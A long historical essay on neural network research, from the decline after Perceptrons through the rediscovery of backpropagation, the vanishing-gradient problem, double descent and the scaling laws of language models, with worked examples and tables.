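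Olazaran concludes that the closure of neural network research led people to read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were not worth pursuing, rather than the other way around. On this account, Minsky and Papert's opinion of layered machines carried authority because no one was in a position to contest it. By 1969 Widrow was working on antennas, the SRI group was building a robot with ARPA's money, and Rosenblatt could not recruit allies. Symbolic AI had working programs, privileged access to computers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and a technology that was improving every year. Readers who already thought neural networks were finished could find a respectable reason for that view in the book.

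Olazaran assumes that closures create the winning side's superiority, so he would have classed the book's persuasive force as a result of closure whatever the dates. But the dates independently support his main point, because a book published in 1969 cannot have ended a contract in 1966. The timing also fits the account of Newell, who was on the winning side. He judged in 1983 that symbolic AI had emerged as a separate field by about 1965, but could name no event that marked it. Olazaran suggests that the event was the crisis of neural networks.

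He calls the book the "last push" for the closure, but he thinks that its arguments had already hurt the field by the mid-1960s, when they circulated in talks, papers and conference quarrels. Minsky and Papert meant the book to have an effect. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing funding and energy wasted on misguided applications, and Minsky recalled that neural-network researchers had been asking for money to build bigger machines. Their critique, which began around 1961, may therefore have contributed to the decline, but the decline was nearly complete by the time the book appeared.

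The book could still keep newcomers away. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and had proved all the easy conjectures, leaving nothing for students to do, and that ten years then passed without another significant paper on the subject. Taken literally, his claim is about the theory of single-layer perceptrons, a topic that a thorough book could reasonably finish. It does not explain why students avoided layered networks, about which the book proved almost nothing. The negative verdict on those networks is needed to explain that, and some students presumably took it from the book or from people who had read it.

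Nobody can measure the book's effect on the decline from interviews alone. Olazaran relies on participants' testimony, and their numbers are imprecise. Minsky spoke of perhaps thousands of projects in the early 1960s, whereas his own book had estimated as many as a hundred groups. A yearly count of neural network papers or of citations to Rosenblatt, like the one Radomski and colleagues made for ulcer research, would show whether the decline steepened after 1969.

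### The argument from absent rivals

The closure of neural network research also became evidence for the symbolic approach. In 1976, Newell and Simon defended the hypothesis that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. They gave positive evidence, such as the success of their programs, and also counted the lack of specific rival hypotheses in its favor.

The absence of rivals can count in favour of a theory if rivals had a fair chance to appear. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a well-funded field would have had an 80% chance of producing a convincing rival by 1976 if neural networks were a sound approach, and a 5% chance if they were not. Finding no rival then multiplies the odds that the approach is sound by 0.20/0.95, or about a fifth. Now suppose that hardly anyone worked on neural networks, so that even a sound approach would have had only a 10% chance. The multiplier becomes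 0.90/0.95, and the absence of a rival is almost no evidence against the approach.

By 1976 the situation in the United States was much closer to the second case, and leaders of symbolic AI had helped cause this. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main early collection of AI papers, because progress in the field was "barely discernible". Symbolic programs were producing better results at the time, but a student who learned the subject from that collection would not have read about any rival approach, and might well have concluded that there were none.

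Newell and Simon can be partly defended. The neural models of the mid-1970s dealt with memory and how the brain wires itself. None of them explained how anyone proves a theorem or plays chess, so they were not competing hypotheses about the kind of intelligence Newell and Simon studied.

### What survived the 1970s

Some researchers continued to work on neural networks. Olazaran lists Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Michael Arbib, Jack Cowan and Leon Cooper in the United States, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Igor Aleksander and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe. Much of their work moved away from AI towards psychology and neuroscience. Anderson, Kohonen and Willshaw studied associative memory, in which a network stores patterns across all its connections and recalls a whole pattern when given part of it. Willshaw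 and von der Malsburg modelled how nerve fibres come to connect one sheet of cells to another so that neighbouring cells in the first link to neighbouring cells in the second.

Some work outside the West bore directly on the question Minsky and Papert had left open. In 1967 Amari described a way to train layered classifiers by repeated small corrections to their weights. In Kiev, Alexey Ivakhnenko built networks one layer at a time. For each layer, he fitted candidate units to the data, kept those that did best on separate data, and used their outputs as inputs to the next layer. By 1971 he had described a network with eight layers. That same year, Minsky and Papert told their funders that almost nothing was known about a machine with one hidden layer. Ivakhnenko's units computed polynomials and had no thresholds, so he did not solve the problem as Rosenblatt had posed it, but he showed that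 depth was not in itself an obstacle.

Olazaran finds that research on neural networks stayed relatively strong in Europe while it nearly vanished from American AI. When James Lighthill reported on the state of AI to a British research council in 1973, he gave computer models of the nervous system as much space as symbolic AI. Since the 1969 book's theorems were equally true in both places, the contrast suggests that local conditions, above all ARPA's concentration of money and computers in a few symbolic AI centres, did more than the mathematics to cause the decline. This is weak evidence, though, because many Europeans were studying the brain and did not need their networks to compete with symbolic programs, so a result about what the networks could not compute mattered less to them.

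Symbolic AI soon had funding troubles of its own. ARPA increasingly demanded practical missions, and in the 1970s it cut funding for Shakey. A neural-network group that had survived until then would probably have faced the same pressure, regardless of opinion about perceptrons.

Participants say the closure left researchers isolated from one another. Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting at La Jolla, California, in 1979. Anderson's reason was that people were doing much the same thing without knowing it. Some talented researchers also left the field. David Marr published neural models of the brain between 1969 and 1971, then decided that explanations in terms of neurons were missing something, and became a leading figure in symbolic work on vision.

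### What the hardware of 1970 allowed

Yovits's remark about the means of implementation bears on how much the field lost by stopping. If no computer of the period could have trained a useful network, it lost little. TD-Gammon provides a rough check. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained this program in the early 1990s by having it play backgammon against itself until it approached the level of the best human players. By a rough count, its small network had 10,000 weights, each evaluation of a position took two operations per weight, a game required 1,000 evaluations, and training took a million games, for a total of 2 × 10¹³ operations.

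The CDC 7600, the fastest computer on the market in 1969, managed around 10 million operations a second in practice, so the training run would have taken 2 million seconds, or 23 days. The machine cost about 5 million dollars. Written off over five years, that comes to about 63,000 dollars for 23 days, not counting the operators' pay. One training run would have cost more than an ONR grant of the size Denicoff remembered, and developing a program takes many runs.

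Smaller experiments needed far less computation. Training a network with 1,000 weights on a million examples takes 6 × 10⁹ operations, at about six operations per weight per example. The table compares the two tasks on the CDC 7600 and on a modest laboratory computer, assumed here to do 10,000 operations a second.

| Task | Operations | CDC 7600 | Laboratory computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights, a million examples | 6 × 10⁹ | 10 minutes | 7 days |
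| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 23 days | 63 years |

Yovits was therefore right that building a system useful enough to impress a funder took weeks on a national laboratory's best machine. But he was wrong if he meant that researchers could learn nothing worthwhile with less computing. A university group in 1970 could have trained a small layered network on exclusive-or, parity or simple shapes. Researchers made their case in the 1986 revival with experiments of about that size.

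Special hardware might have narrowed the gap. Minos already had 6,600 adjustable weights, nearly as many as TD-Gammon, and a machine that changes all its weights at once is not slowed by changing them one after another, as an ordinary computer is. But the builders would have had to store the weights precisely enough for small corrections to add up, and find circuits that could carry error signals back to the hidden units. They would also have needed to know what those signals should be. The calculation covers only the price of the arithmetic, and in 1970 the neural-network groups in the United States had no working method that could use it.

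## Objections to backpropagation drawn from small networks and worst-case theorems

Backpropagation, the method that the American groups of 1970 lacked, calculates how to change every weight in a layered network, including the weights that lead into hidden units. Developers still train almost every neural network with it. Several people worked it out between the late 1950s and the early 1980s, but most of the colleagues they showed it to found a reason not to pursue it. After it revived the field in 1986, critics and mathematicians raised new objections, some of them theorems, and nearly all of these were true of the networks they described.

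### One training step by hand

In a chain of three units, the input unit sends the signal 1 to a hidden unit through a weight of 0.4, and the hidden unit sends its output to the output unit through a weight of 0.5. The correct output is 1. Each unit after the input turns its total input *t* into the output 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth S-shaped curve called the *sigmoid*, whereas Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

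1. **Run the network forwards.** The hidden unit's total is 0.4, so its output is 0.599. The output unit's total is 0.5 × 0.599 = 0.299, so the network's answer is 0.574, which is 0.426 too low.
2. **Find the output unit's error signal.** The slope of the sigmoid at an output *o* is *o*(1 − *o*), here 0.244. The error signal is the error times the slope, 0.426 × 0.244 = 0.104.
3. **Pass it back.** The examples give no correct output for the hidden unit. But a change in its output affects the answer only through the weight of 0.5, so its error signal is 0.104 × 0.5, times its own slope of 0.240, which makes 0.0125.
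4. **Change the weights.** Each weight changes by the error signal of the unit it leads into, times the signal that came along it, times a constant called the learning rate (1 in this example). The second weight rises by 0.104 × 0.599 to 0.562, and the first by 0.0125 to 0.4125.

The network now outputs 0.584 instead of 0.574. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the error signals from all the units it feeds.

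*Gradient descent* treats the error as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it, and each step goes a little way downhill. Minsky had once experimented with a learning machine that found the slope by altering one quantity at a time, which would take 18,629 trials per example for a network of 18,629 weights. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the book chapter that did most to revive the field, that the backward pass is no more complex to compute than the forward one.

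Backpropagation does not work with an abrupt threshold, because the threshold's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Terrence Sejnowski, an early user of the method, told Olazaran that replacing the threshold with a smooth curve seems a tiny change to the assumptions of the 1960s but that "mathematically it's like night to day".

### Discoveries and dismissals

Control engineers were using calculations closely related to backpropagation by the late 1950s, and Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published one in 1969. Rosenblatt had coined the name in 1962 for a rule that sent errors back through a network by guesswork, and he said that no quantitative theory of such systems existed. Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970 to trace rounding errors through long computations.

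Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, told Olazaran that in 1970 or 1971 he presented backpropagation to Minsky as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky answered that every modeller knew neurons were on-or-off devices. In another interview, which Yuxi Liu reproduces in the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, Werbos recalled Minsky adding that nobody would believe two non-biologists who contradicted the biologists.

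Werbos's thesis committee at first found the idea too complicated and asked for theorems. In 1972 he reduced it to a twenty-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron. The committee then agreed that it would work but considered it too slight for a Harvard doctorate. He graduated in 1974 by applying the method to a political scientist's model of nationalism. The following year he lent the thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether a better title would have helped, or whether he had been too "tuned away" from neural networks for it to matter.

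Minsky remembered Werbos's idea when Olazaran interviewed him. He called it "certainly trivial" and said he had not thought it practical, because the computers of 1970 were slow and expensive and such procedures usually got stuck. His account supports the core of Werbos's story, which is the best evidence that the verdict on neural networks delayed backpropagation. Werbos also claimed priority. He believed that his idea had reached the 1986 group by word of mouth, which David Rumelhart, the group's leader, firmly denied.

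People who liked neural networks dismissed backpropagation too. Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, had read *Perceptrons* and set out to train more than one layer. When he found the method in 1982 and showed it to Hinton, Hinton raised an objection from Rosenblatt's book: if all the hidden units start with equal weights, they receive equal error signals and stay identical. Hinton also expected the method to get stuck, and he lost interest when it failed to produce an obscure effect he was looking for. He preferred the *Boltzmann machine*, a network of random on-or-off units that he had helped invent and whose theory he found more beautiful. Rumelhart also had doubts, and at a meeting in 1983 he chose to lecture on a different method.

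Boltzmann machines turned out to be very slow. Hinton went back to backpropagation and asked for volunteers to program it, but his students had absorbed his arguments against it and refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. In the first test the hidden weights did not have the structure he expected, and he took this for another failure until he saw that the error was zero. Starting with small random weights was a known remedy for his first objection, and he could have tested the second at any time in those years.

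Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, doubts that the delay did much harm, because little useful could have come of backpropagation on the computers of the 1970s. This is consistent with what a TD-Gammon run would have cost in 1970. Papert told Olazaran that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding, but that anyone who wanted to work on backpropagation then would not have got much funding.

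### What the 1986 experiments showed

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams first issued the chapter in September 1985 as a technical report for the Office of Naval Research, which had funded Rosenblatt's perceptron. A short version, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, appeared in *Nature* in 1986. The chapter's networks were tiny, and some of their tasks came from *Perceptrons*.

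| Task | Hidden units | Passes through all the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 558 |
| Symmetry of a string of six digits | 2 | 1,208 |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 2,825 |
| Adding two two-digit binary numbers | 3 | 3,020 |

The network trained on parity counted the zeros in the input, essentially the same method that lets a Gamba machine escape the parity theorem. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution before they examined the trained network. They also trained a network to tell a T from a C in any position and orientation, a task of order three in Minsky and Papert's terms. Each hidden unit received input from a three-by-three patch of squares, and all the hidden units had to share the same weights. Later image-recognition networks use the same technique.

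The group claimed to have answered the challenge in *Perceptrons* and to have shown that its "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". By one count that Olazaran reports, the field grew from 200 members to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. About 160 people attended the 1986 meeting in Snowbird, Utah, where Widrow had to introduce himself because nobody recognised him, and 1,500 attended a conference in San Diego a year later. DARPA (formerly ARPA) considered a programme of $390 million over eight years and approved $33 million over 28 months. One goal of the programme was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established techniques.

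### Getting stuck

Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with an epilogue on the new work. They wrote that backpropagation was merely a way to compute a gradient, that hill-climbing methods almost always became impractical as problems grew, and that "virtually nothing has been proved" about where backpropagation would work. Olazaran observes that this criticism did not have the effect of their earlier one, and attributes the difference to a changed balance of power. It must also have mattered that anyone with a small computer could now run the method and see the result.

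Critics worried mainly about *local minima*, points where every small change to the weights increases the error although a lower error is possible elsewhere. In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues had found two that got stuck at the same local minimum, where the network output 0.5 for two of the four patterns however long training continued. In binary addition with the minimum of two hidden units, about half the runs failed because the hidden unit needed for the first column's carry had already learned a different function. In those runs, the trained network got every sum right except 3 + 3.

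Adding one hidden unit fixed this problem every time. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, also found that the average number of presentations needed to learn exclusive-or fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. Both results suggested that spare units make a network easier to train, whereas Minsky and Papert had expected larger size to make training harder. Later experience with much larger networks is consistent with these results. According to Liu, the local minima of those networks are almost as good as the best solution.

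Local minima were a real problem in the smallest networks but became unimportant in larger ones. A rough argument makes this plausible. A point is a local minimum only if the loss landscape curves upwards in every direction, and a large network has millions of directions. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, about one flat point in a million would be a minimum in a landscape of twenty dimensions. Real landscapes are not random in this way, so the figure is only an illustration.

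### Slow learning and large weights

The parity network needed 2,825 passes through sixteen patterns, or 45,200 trials. Minsky and Papert asked whether this was "a good result or a bad result" and said nobody could tell without knowing why the procedure took so many trials. The network has 25 weights and thresholds, so the run would have taken only about eleven minutes on a modest laboratory computer of 1970.

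The real difficulty was how quickly training time grew with the number of inputs. In 1988 Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens measured it for parity tasks of two to eight inputs and found that it rose roughly as 4ⁿ for n inputs. At that rate twenty inputs take about 17 million times as long as eight. Minsky and Papert were right about this difficulty, and larger networks have not removed it in general. Flipping any one input reverses the correct answer, so no smaller group of inputs gives any evidence about it, and gradient descent has nothing to follow until it has nearly the whole solution. Photographs and speech do contain partial clues, as when an edge is some evidence for a face, so parity is a poor guide to what backpropagation can learn. Block had made the same objection in 1970 to the use of parity against the perceptron.

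The objection about very large weights has two forms. The first is that a sigmoid unit reaches exactly 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so a network trained towards those targets never reaches them. Rumelhart and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9 instead. The more serious form is that the weights grow with the size of the task. Their symmetry network needs only two hidden units because its weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each half-string a distinct total. For a string of forty digits, the same design needs a largest weight 524,288 times its smallest. The large weights come from making the network as small as possible. A network with forty hidden units can do the same job with no weight larger than 1, using two units for each mirrored pair, one that fires if only the left digit is 1 and one that fires if only the right digit is 1.

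The epilogue's claim that "multi-layer networks will be no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons" was false as worded. A deep network can first mark which lit points are adjacent, then which are within two steps of each other, then four, and so on. On the Mark 1's retina of 400 points, nine doublings of the distance cover every possible path, and each doubling takes at most 64 million simple units. This proves only that suitable weights exist, not that backpropagation would find them, and in 1988 nobody could have tried to train a network that large.

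### Two theorems about training

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of three units, two hidden and one output, is *NP-complete*. The network could have any number of inputs, and the task was to decide whether any weights fit every example in a given list. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists.

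*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* proves less about large networks than its title suggests. The result covers units with abrupt thresholds, and Blum and Rivest left sigmoids as an open question. It also requires a perfect fit to examples that an adversary may choose, by a network of fixed size. Fitting is easy if the network can grow. Each "yes" example gets its own hidden unit, with a weight of +1 from every input that is on, −1 from every input that is off, and a threshold just below the number of inputs that are on. That unit fires only for its own example, and the output unit fires if any hidden unit does. A thousand examples need at most a thousand hidden units. This network only memorises its examples and is useless on new ones, but it shows that the difficulty comes from the limit on size.

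Blum and Rivest themselves concluded that one should choose the network to suit the problem. They described a hard-to-train network whose output unit takes the exclusive-or of two hidden units, and showed that a single threshold unit can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. The exclusive-or depends only on whether the two hidden totals lie on opposite sides of their thresholds, which is given by the sign of the product of their differences from those thresholds. That product expands into a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products, and standard methods find the weights quickly. Their theorem still holds, but it has hardly mattered in practice for networks larger than the problem requires.

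The second result came in 1989, when Brady, Raghavan and Slawny published sets of examples that the old perceptron rule classifies correctly and backpropagation does not. An invented case shows how this can happen. A single sigmoid unit has one input, and its targets are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". A hundred "no" examples lie at 0, a hundred "yes" examples at 10, and one more "yes" at 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the two classes. But a curve that is low at 0 and above one half at 1 is so steep that its output at 10 is practically 1, which overshoots the target by 0.1. Over a hundred examples, the squared error adds up to 1.0. A gentler curve fits both large groups exactly and outputs 0.15 for the lone example, for a total squared error of about 0.57. The curve with the lowest total error therefore misclassifies the lone example, and even perfect gradient descent will find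 that curve.

The failure comes from the error measure, which penalises correct outputs for going beyond their targets. Eduardo Sontag and Héctor Sussmann showed in the same year that if such outputs count as no error, a unit without hidden layers always reaches correct weights when they exist. The steep curve in the example then adds no error. The objection was correct, and changing the error measure removed it for units without hidden layers. Brady and his colleagues also had failing examples with hidden layers, which this change does not cover.

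### Error signals that vanish with depth

The hidden unit in the worked example received an error signal of 0.0125 when the output unit's was 0.104, about eight times smaller. Each layer multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope *o*(1 − *o*), which is never more than 0.25 and is much less when a unit is nearly on or nearly off. With one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1, the fraction that survives is:

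| Layers passed | All units at 0.5 (slope 0.25) | All units at 0.9 (slope 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.0000059 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.000000000035 |

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the derivative of the sigmoid at each layer, and that derivative is at most 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, less than one millionth of the signal is left after ten layers. The layers nearest the input therefore hardly change, and the later layers receive inputs still shaped mostly by the random starting weights. Larger weights do not reliably help. A weight of 4 cancels the 0.25 when the unit's output is exactly 0.5, but it also pushes the output away from 0.5, and still larger weights can make the signal explode.

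In a 1991 German diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter analysed how error signals shrink in *recurrent* networks. These networks feed their outputs back into themselves to handle sequences, so a signal from a hundred steps ago has passed through the equivalent of a hundred layers. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi proved that if such a network stores information reliably, by settling into a state that resists noise, the influence of early inputs on the error signal must shrink exponentially. This makes it hard for the network to learn what to store.

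Vanishing gradients were the most serious objection, because making a network larger does not cure them and making it deeper makes them worse. The remedies were changes in network design. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *long short-term memory*, whose memory cells pass their content to the next step with a factor of exactly 1, while learned gates protect it from disturbance. It could bridge gaps of more than a thousand steps. The 1994 proof assumes a factor below 1, so it does not apply to these cells. For networks without feedback, researchers around 2010 began choosing the size of the starting weights so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. They also replaced the sigmoid with the *rectified linear unit*, which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the slopes of active units do not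 shrink the gradient as it passes back through the layers.

### What reopened deep networks

The return to deep networks began in 2006 with the line of work that had once kept Hinton away from backpropagation. He, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a deep network one layer at a time. They treated each pair of layers as a simplified Boltzmann machine, which learns to model its input without being given correct answers, and then adjusted the whole network together. Its error on a standard test of handwritten digits was 1.25%, against 1.4% for the support vector machine, a leading rival method. The gain was small, but it showed that networks with several hidden layers could be trained. The method worked because the first stage left the weights at a good starting point for the second.

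Four years later Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and two colleagues in Switzerland showed that the first stage was unnecessary. They used ordinary backpropagation on a graphics processor to train networks with up to five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, adding training images made by distorting the originals, and reached an error of 0.35%. The networks still used S-shaped units, so with enough computation and data the vanishing signal did not prevent training at this depth.

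A result from the 2012 ImageNet contest changed most people's minds. Programs in the contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered networks with eight layers of trainable weights, about 60 million parameters and rectified linear units. They trained each network on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two graphics processors built for video games. Their entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on additional images, and missed the correct category for 15.3% of photographs. A single network trained without the additional images missed 18.2%, and the best rival, which used hand-designed features, missed 26.2%.

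AlexNet was trained with the 1986 method, and its shared weights went back to the T and C experiment and to earlier work by Fukushima. Its rectified units were more recent, and in a smaller experiment they had trained six times as fast as S-shaped ones. No single change accounts for the result, because the network also had a thousand times as many parameters as the best digit-reading network of 1998 and was trained on a data set that did not exist before 2009.

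### Whether there was a second closure

Many researchers call the years from the mid-1990s to 2006 a second winter for neural networks. In 2003 Patrice Simard, one of the three who had proved the 1994 result, wrote with two Microsoft colleagues that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of the field's leading conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, had pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and those with "support vector machine" more likely.

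Part of the appeal of support vector machines was that they avoided problems raised in the old objections to backpropagation. Training one means minimizing a function with a single valley, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the method came with theorems about how well it would do on new examples. In a comparison of digit-reading methods that Yann LeCun and his colleagues published in 1998, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. On data sets of that size, a researcher who preferred the method with guarantees gave up very little accuracy.

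Work on neural networks did not decline as it had in the 1970s. The specialist journals of the late 1980s kept appearing, and engineers went on using small networks for control and forecasting. By the end of the 1990s, a system built by LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories was reading a sizeable share of American bank cheques. Work on deep networks, however, nearly stopped. Besides the vanishing signal, there was a mathematical reason to avoid them. DARPA's 1988 study had reported that two hidden layers can form any classification region, and theorems of 1989 reduced the number to one. Those theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but they do not bound its size or show that training will find it.

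A few groups carried on. From 2004, a small programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York and Bengio in Montreal, and Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland pursued recurrent networks. The funding was tiny by the field's standards, but unlike Rosenblatt, these researchers held secure posts, trained students and could use each other's results.

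Research on deep networks comes close to meeting the four tests for premature closure. People were working on deep networks when the 1991 and 1994 analyses appeared, and the networks later did what many had thought impractical. The other two tests are doubtful. Bengio and his colleagues had called learning over long intervals "difficult", and half of their paper tried out alternatives, so any reader who concluded that deep networks were hopeless went beyond it. Effort would probably have fallen anyway, because a rival method did as well on the data of the time with far less trouble. The computers and labelled images that would have shown the advantage of depth did not exist until about 2009. The Swiss result of 2010 needed no new training method, which suggests that much of the delay was a wait for those computers and images.

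## Doubts that larger networks would do better

Most objections to backpropagation concerned whether training would succeed, but statisticians worried that successfully trained networks would *overfit*. A network with enough parameters can match its training examples exactly, including mistakes and coincidences, and may then do worse on new data than a smaller network that could only learn the general pattern. Minsky and Papert expected in 1988 that networks would never grow beyond toy problems, but if the statisticians were right, making networks larger would make them worse. When companies began building ever larger language models around 2018, critics instead expected the cost to become unbearable or the models to gain only fluency.

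### The bias-variance argument

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) is the standard statement of the statistical worry. It splits a model's error on new data into two parts. For example, many copies of a network might each train on a different random sample of examples and then receive the same input, whose correct answer is 10. If half the copies answer 5 and half answer 11, the average answer is 8, and its distance from the correct answer, 2, is the *bias*. Each answer is 3 away from the average, so the *variance*, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is 9. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, 4 + 9 = 13.

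A network with one hidden unit can produce few shapes, so it has high bias and low variance, making much the same mistake whatever sample it is trained on. A network with hundreds of units can fit any sample closely, so it has low bias, but its answers vary with the sample. Geman and colleagues concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". As a network grows, its error on new data should therefore fall, reach a minimum and rise again.

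In "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that only more data can lower both bias and variance, and that hard problems would need too much of it. For reading any handwritten character, in any style and lighting, they wrote that a "sufficiently large training set" exists "only in theory". They judged the neural networks of the time largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, however fast the hardware, and advised researchers to build knowledge of each problem into the design.

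Their own experiment with networks did not fit the theory well. They took 1,200 handwritten digits from twelve people, flipped a fifth of the pixels at random to make the task harder, and trained networks with up to 24 hidden units on 200 digits at a time. The theory predicted that variance would keep rising with network size, but it dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete training and still held that variance rises with size.

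Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, reexamined the 1992 graphs and found that variance had fallen over roughly the last two-thirds of the range. Meanwhile, at least seven textbooks had included the trade-off, and one stated as a general rule that more flexible methods have higher variance. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier paper that Neal co-wrote, reports finding no published measurements of bias and variance in neural networks since 1992. When Neal and his colleagues measured them, both fell as the networks became wider.

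### Error that falls a second time

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* how the old curve and the new results fit together. They trained one of their models, which was close in design to Rosenblatt's perceptron, on 10,000 images of digits and kept adding feature detectors.

1. With few detectors, error on new images fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted.
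2. At 10,000 detectors, one per image, the model could just fit every example exactly, and it did no better than guessing on new ones.
3. Beyond that point the error fell again, and the largest models beat the best of the small ones.

They called this *double descent*. A model that can only just fit its examples has essentially one way to do so, and the resulting curve usually swings wildly between the data points. A larger model can fit them in many ways, some of which give smooth curves, and the usual training methods tend to produce one of these. In a small demonstration with ten data points, the overall size of the weights, which indicates how much the curve swings, fell from about 695 with 40 detectors to about 159 with 4,000.

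For ordinary networks, the peak came when the number of parameters roughly equalled the number of examples times the number of outputs. Geman and colleagues had 200 examples and ten outputs, so their peak should lie near 2,000 parameters, or about eight hidden units in their design. That is a third of the way along their graph and close to where the variance started to fall. They may have recorded the second descent in 1992 and taken it for a fault in the training. The evidence is only suggestive, because they stopped training early, which blurs the peak.

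In double descent, a model gets worse as it grows towards the peak in test error, so the effect does not show that bigger is always better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory of the effect "remains elusive" outside simple models. Double descent also cannot explain the best-known successes of large networks. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting the ImageNet photographs exactly might take about a billion parameters. The network that won the 2012 contest had 60 million, which by their count put it on the classical side of the peak, where the textbook curve applies.

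Large language models are mostly on that side too, and they avoided overfitting because of their data. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, which requires no human labeling because the text itself supplies the correct answer. The web therefore provided a training set of the size that Geman and colleagues had thought would exist only in theory. Their division of error into bias and variance still holds, but their forecast about data was wrong, and so was the rule that variance must grow with the number of parameters.

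### Low expectations of language models

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and described GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. Many researchers doubted that such growth could continue or was worth paying for.

Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, objected to the cost. Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says* quotes him in July 2019 as saying of the largest experiments that firms like his could afford, "we are reaching that already". He added that more computation still brought gains. That December he told Knight (2019), a reporter for *Wired*, that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might already be in seven figures, but would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that".

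Others thought that size was irrelevant. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argued in January 2020 that GPT-2 wrote fluently without any stable understanding of its subject, and that researchers should invest in other approaches. In July 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, no amount of text would teach such a system meaning. After GPT-3 came out, a blogger predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing "text that sounds like it is the product of abstract reasoning", but this would achieve little.

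The GPT-3 paper already contained some evidence against the idea that larger networks would improve only in fluency. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time, and the full model almost always did.

### What the scaling laws measured

The case for larger networks rested on measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They measured the *loss*, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2.3, for example, means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 10%.

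Over this whole range the loss fell as a power of model size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Ten times the parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. The exponent for data was 0.095, so ten times the data cut the loss by 20%. For computation, divided in the best way between model and data, it was 0.050, a cut of 11%. The shape of the network mattered little. The formula gives the following values for models with plenty of data:

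| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.74 | 6% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

The last two rows lie beyond the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

These numbers implied that halving the loss through computation alone would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much, so anyone who expected steep costs was right. But the returns were predictable, so a laboratory could calculate the loss a larger run would reach before paying for it. The laws covered only the loss, and nobody had a formula for which abilities would come with a lower loss. They did not contradict Marcus or Bender and Koller, whose doubts were about understanding.

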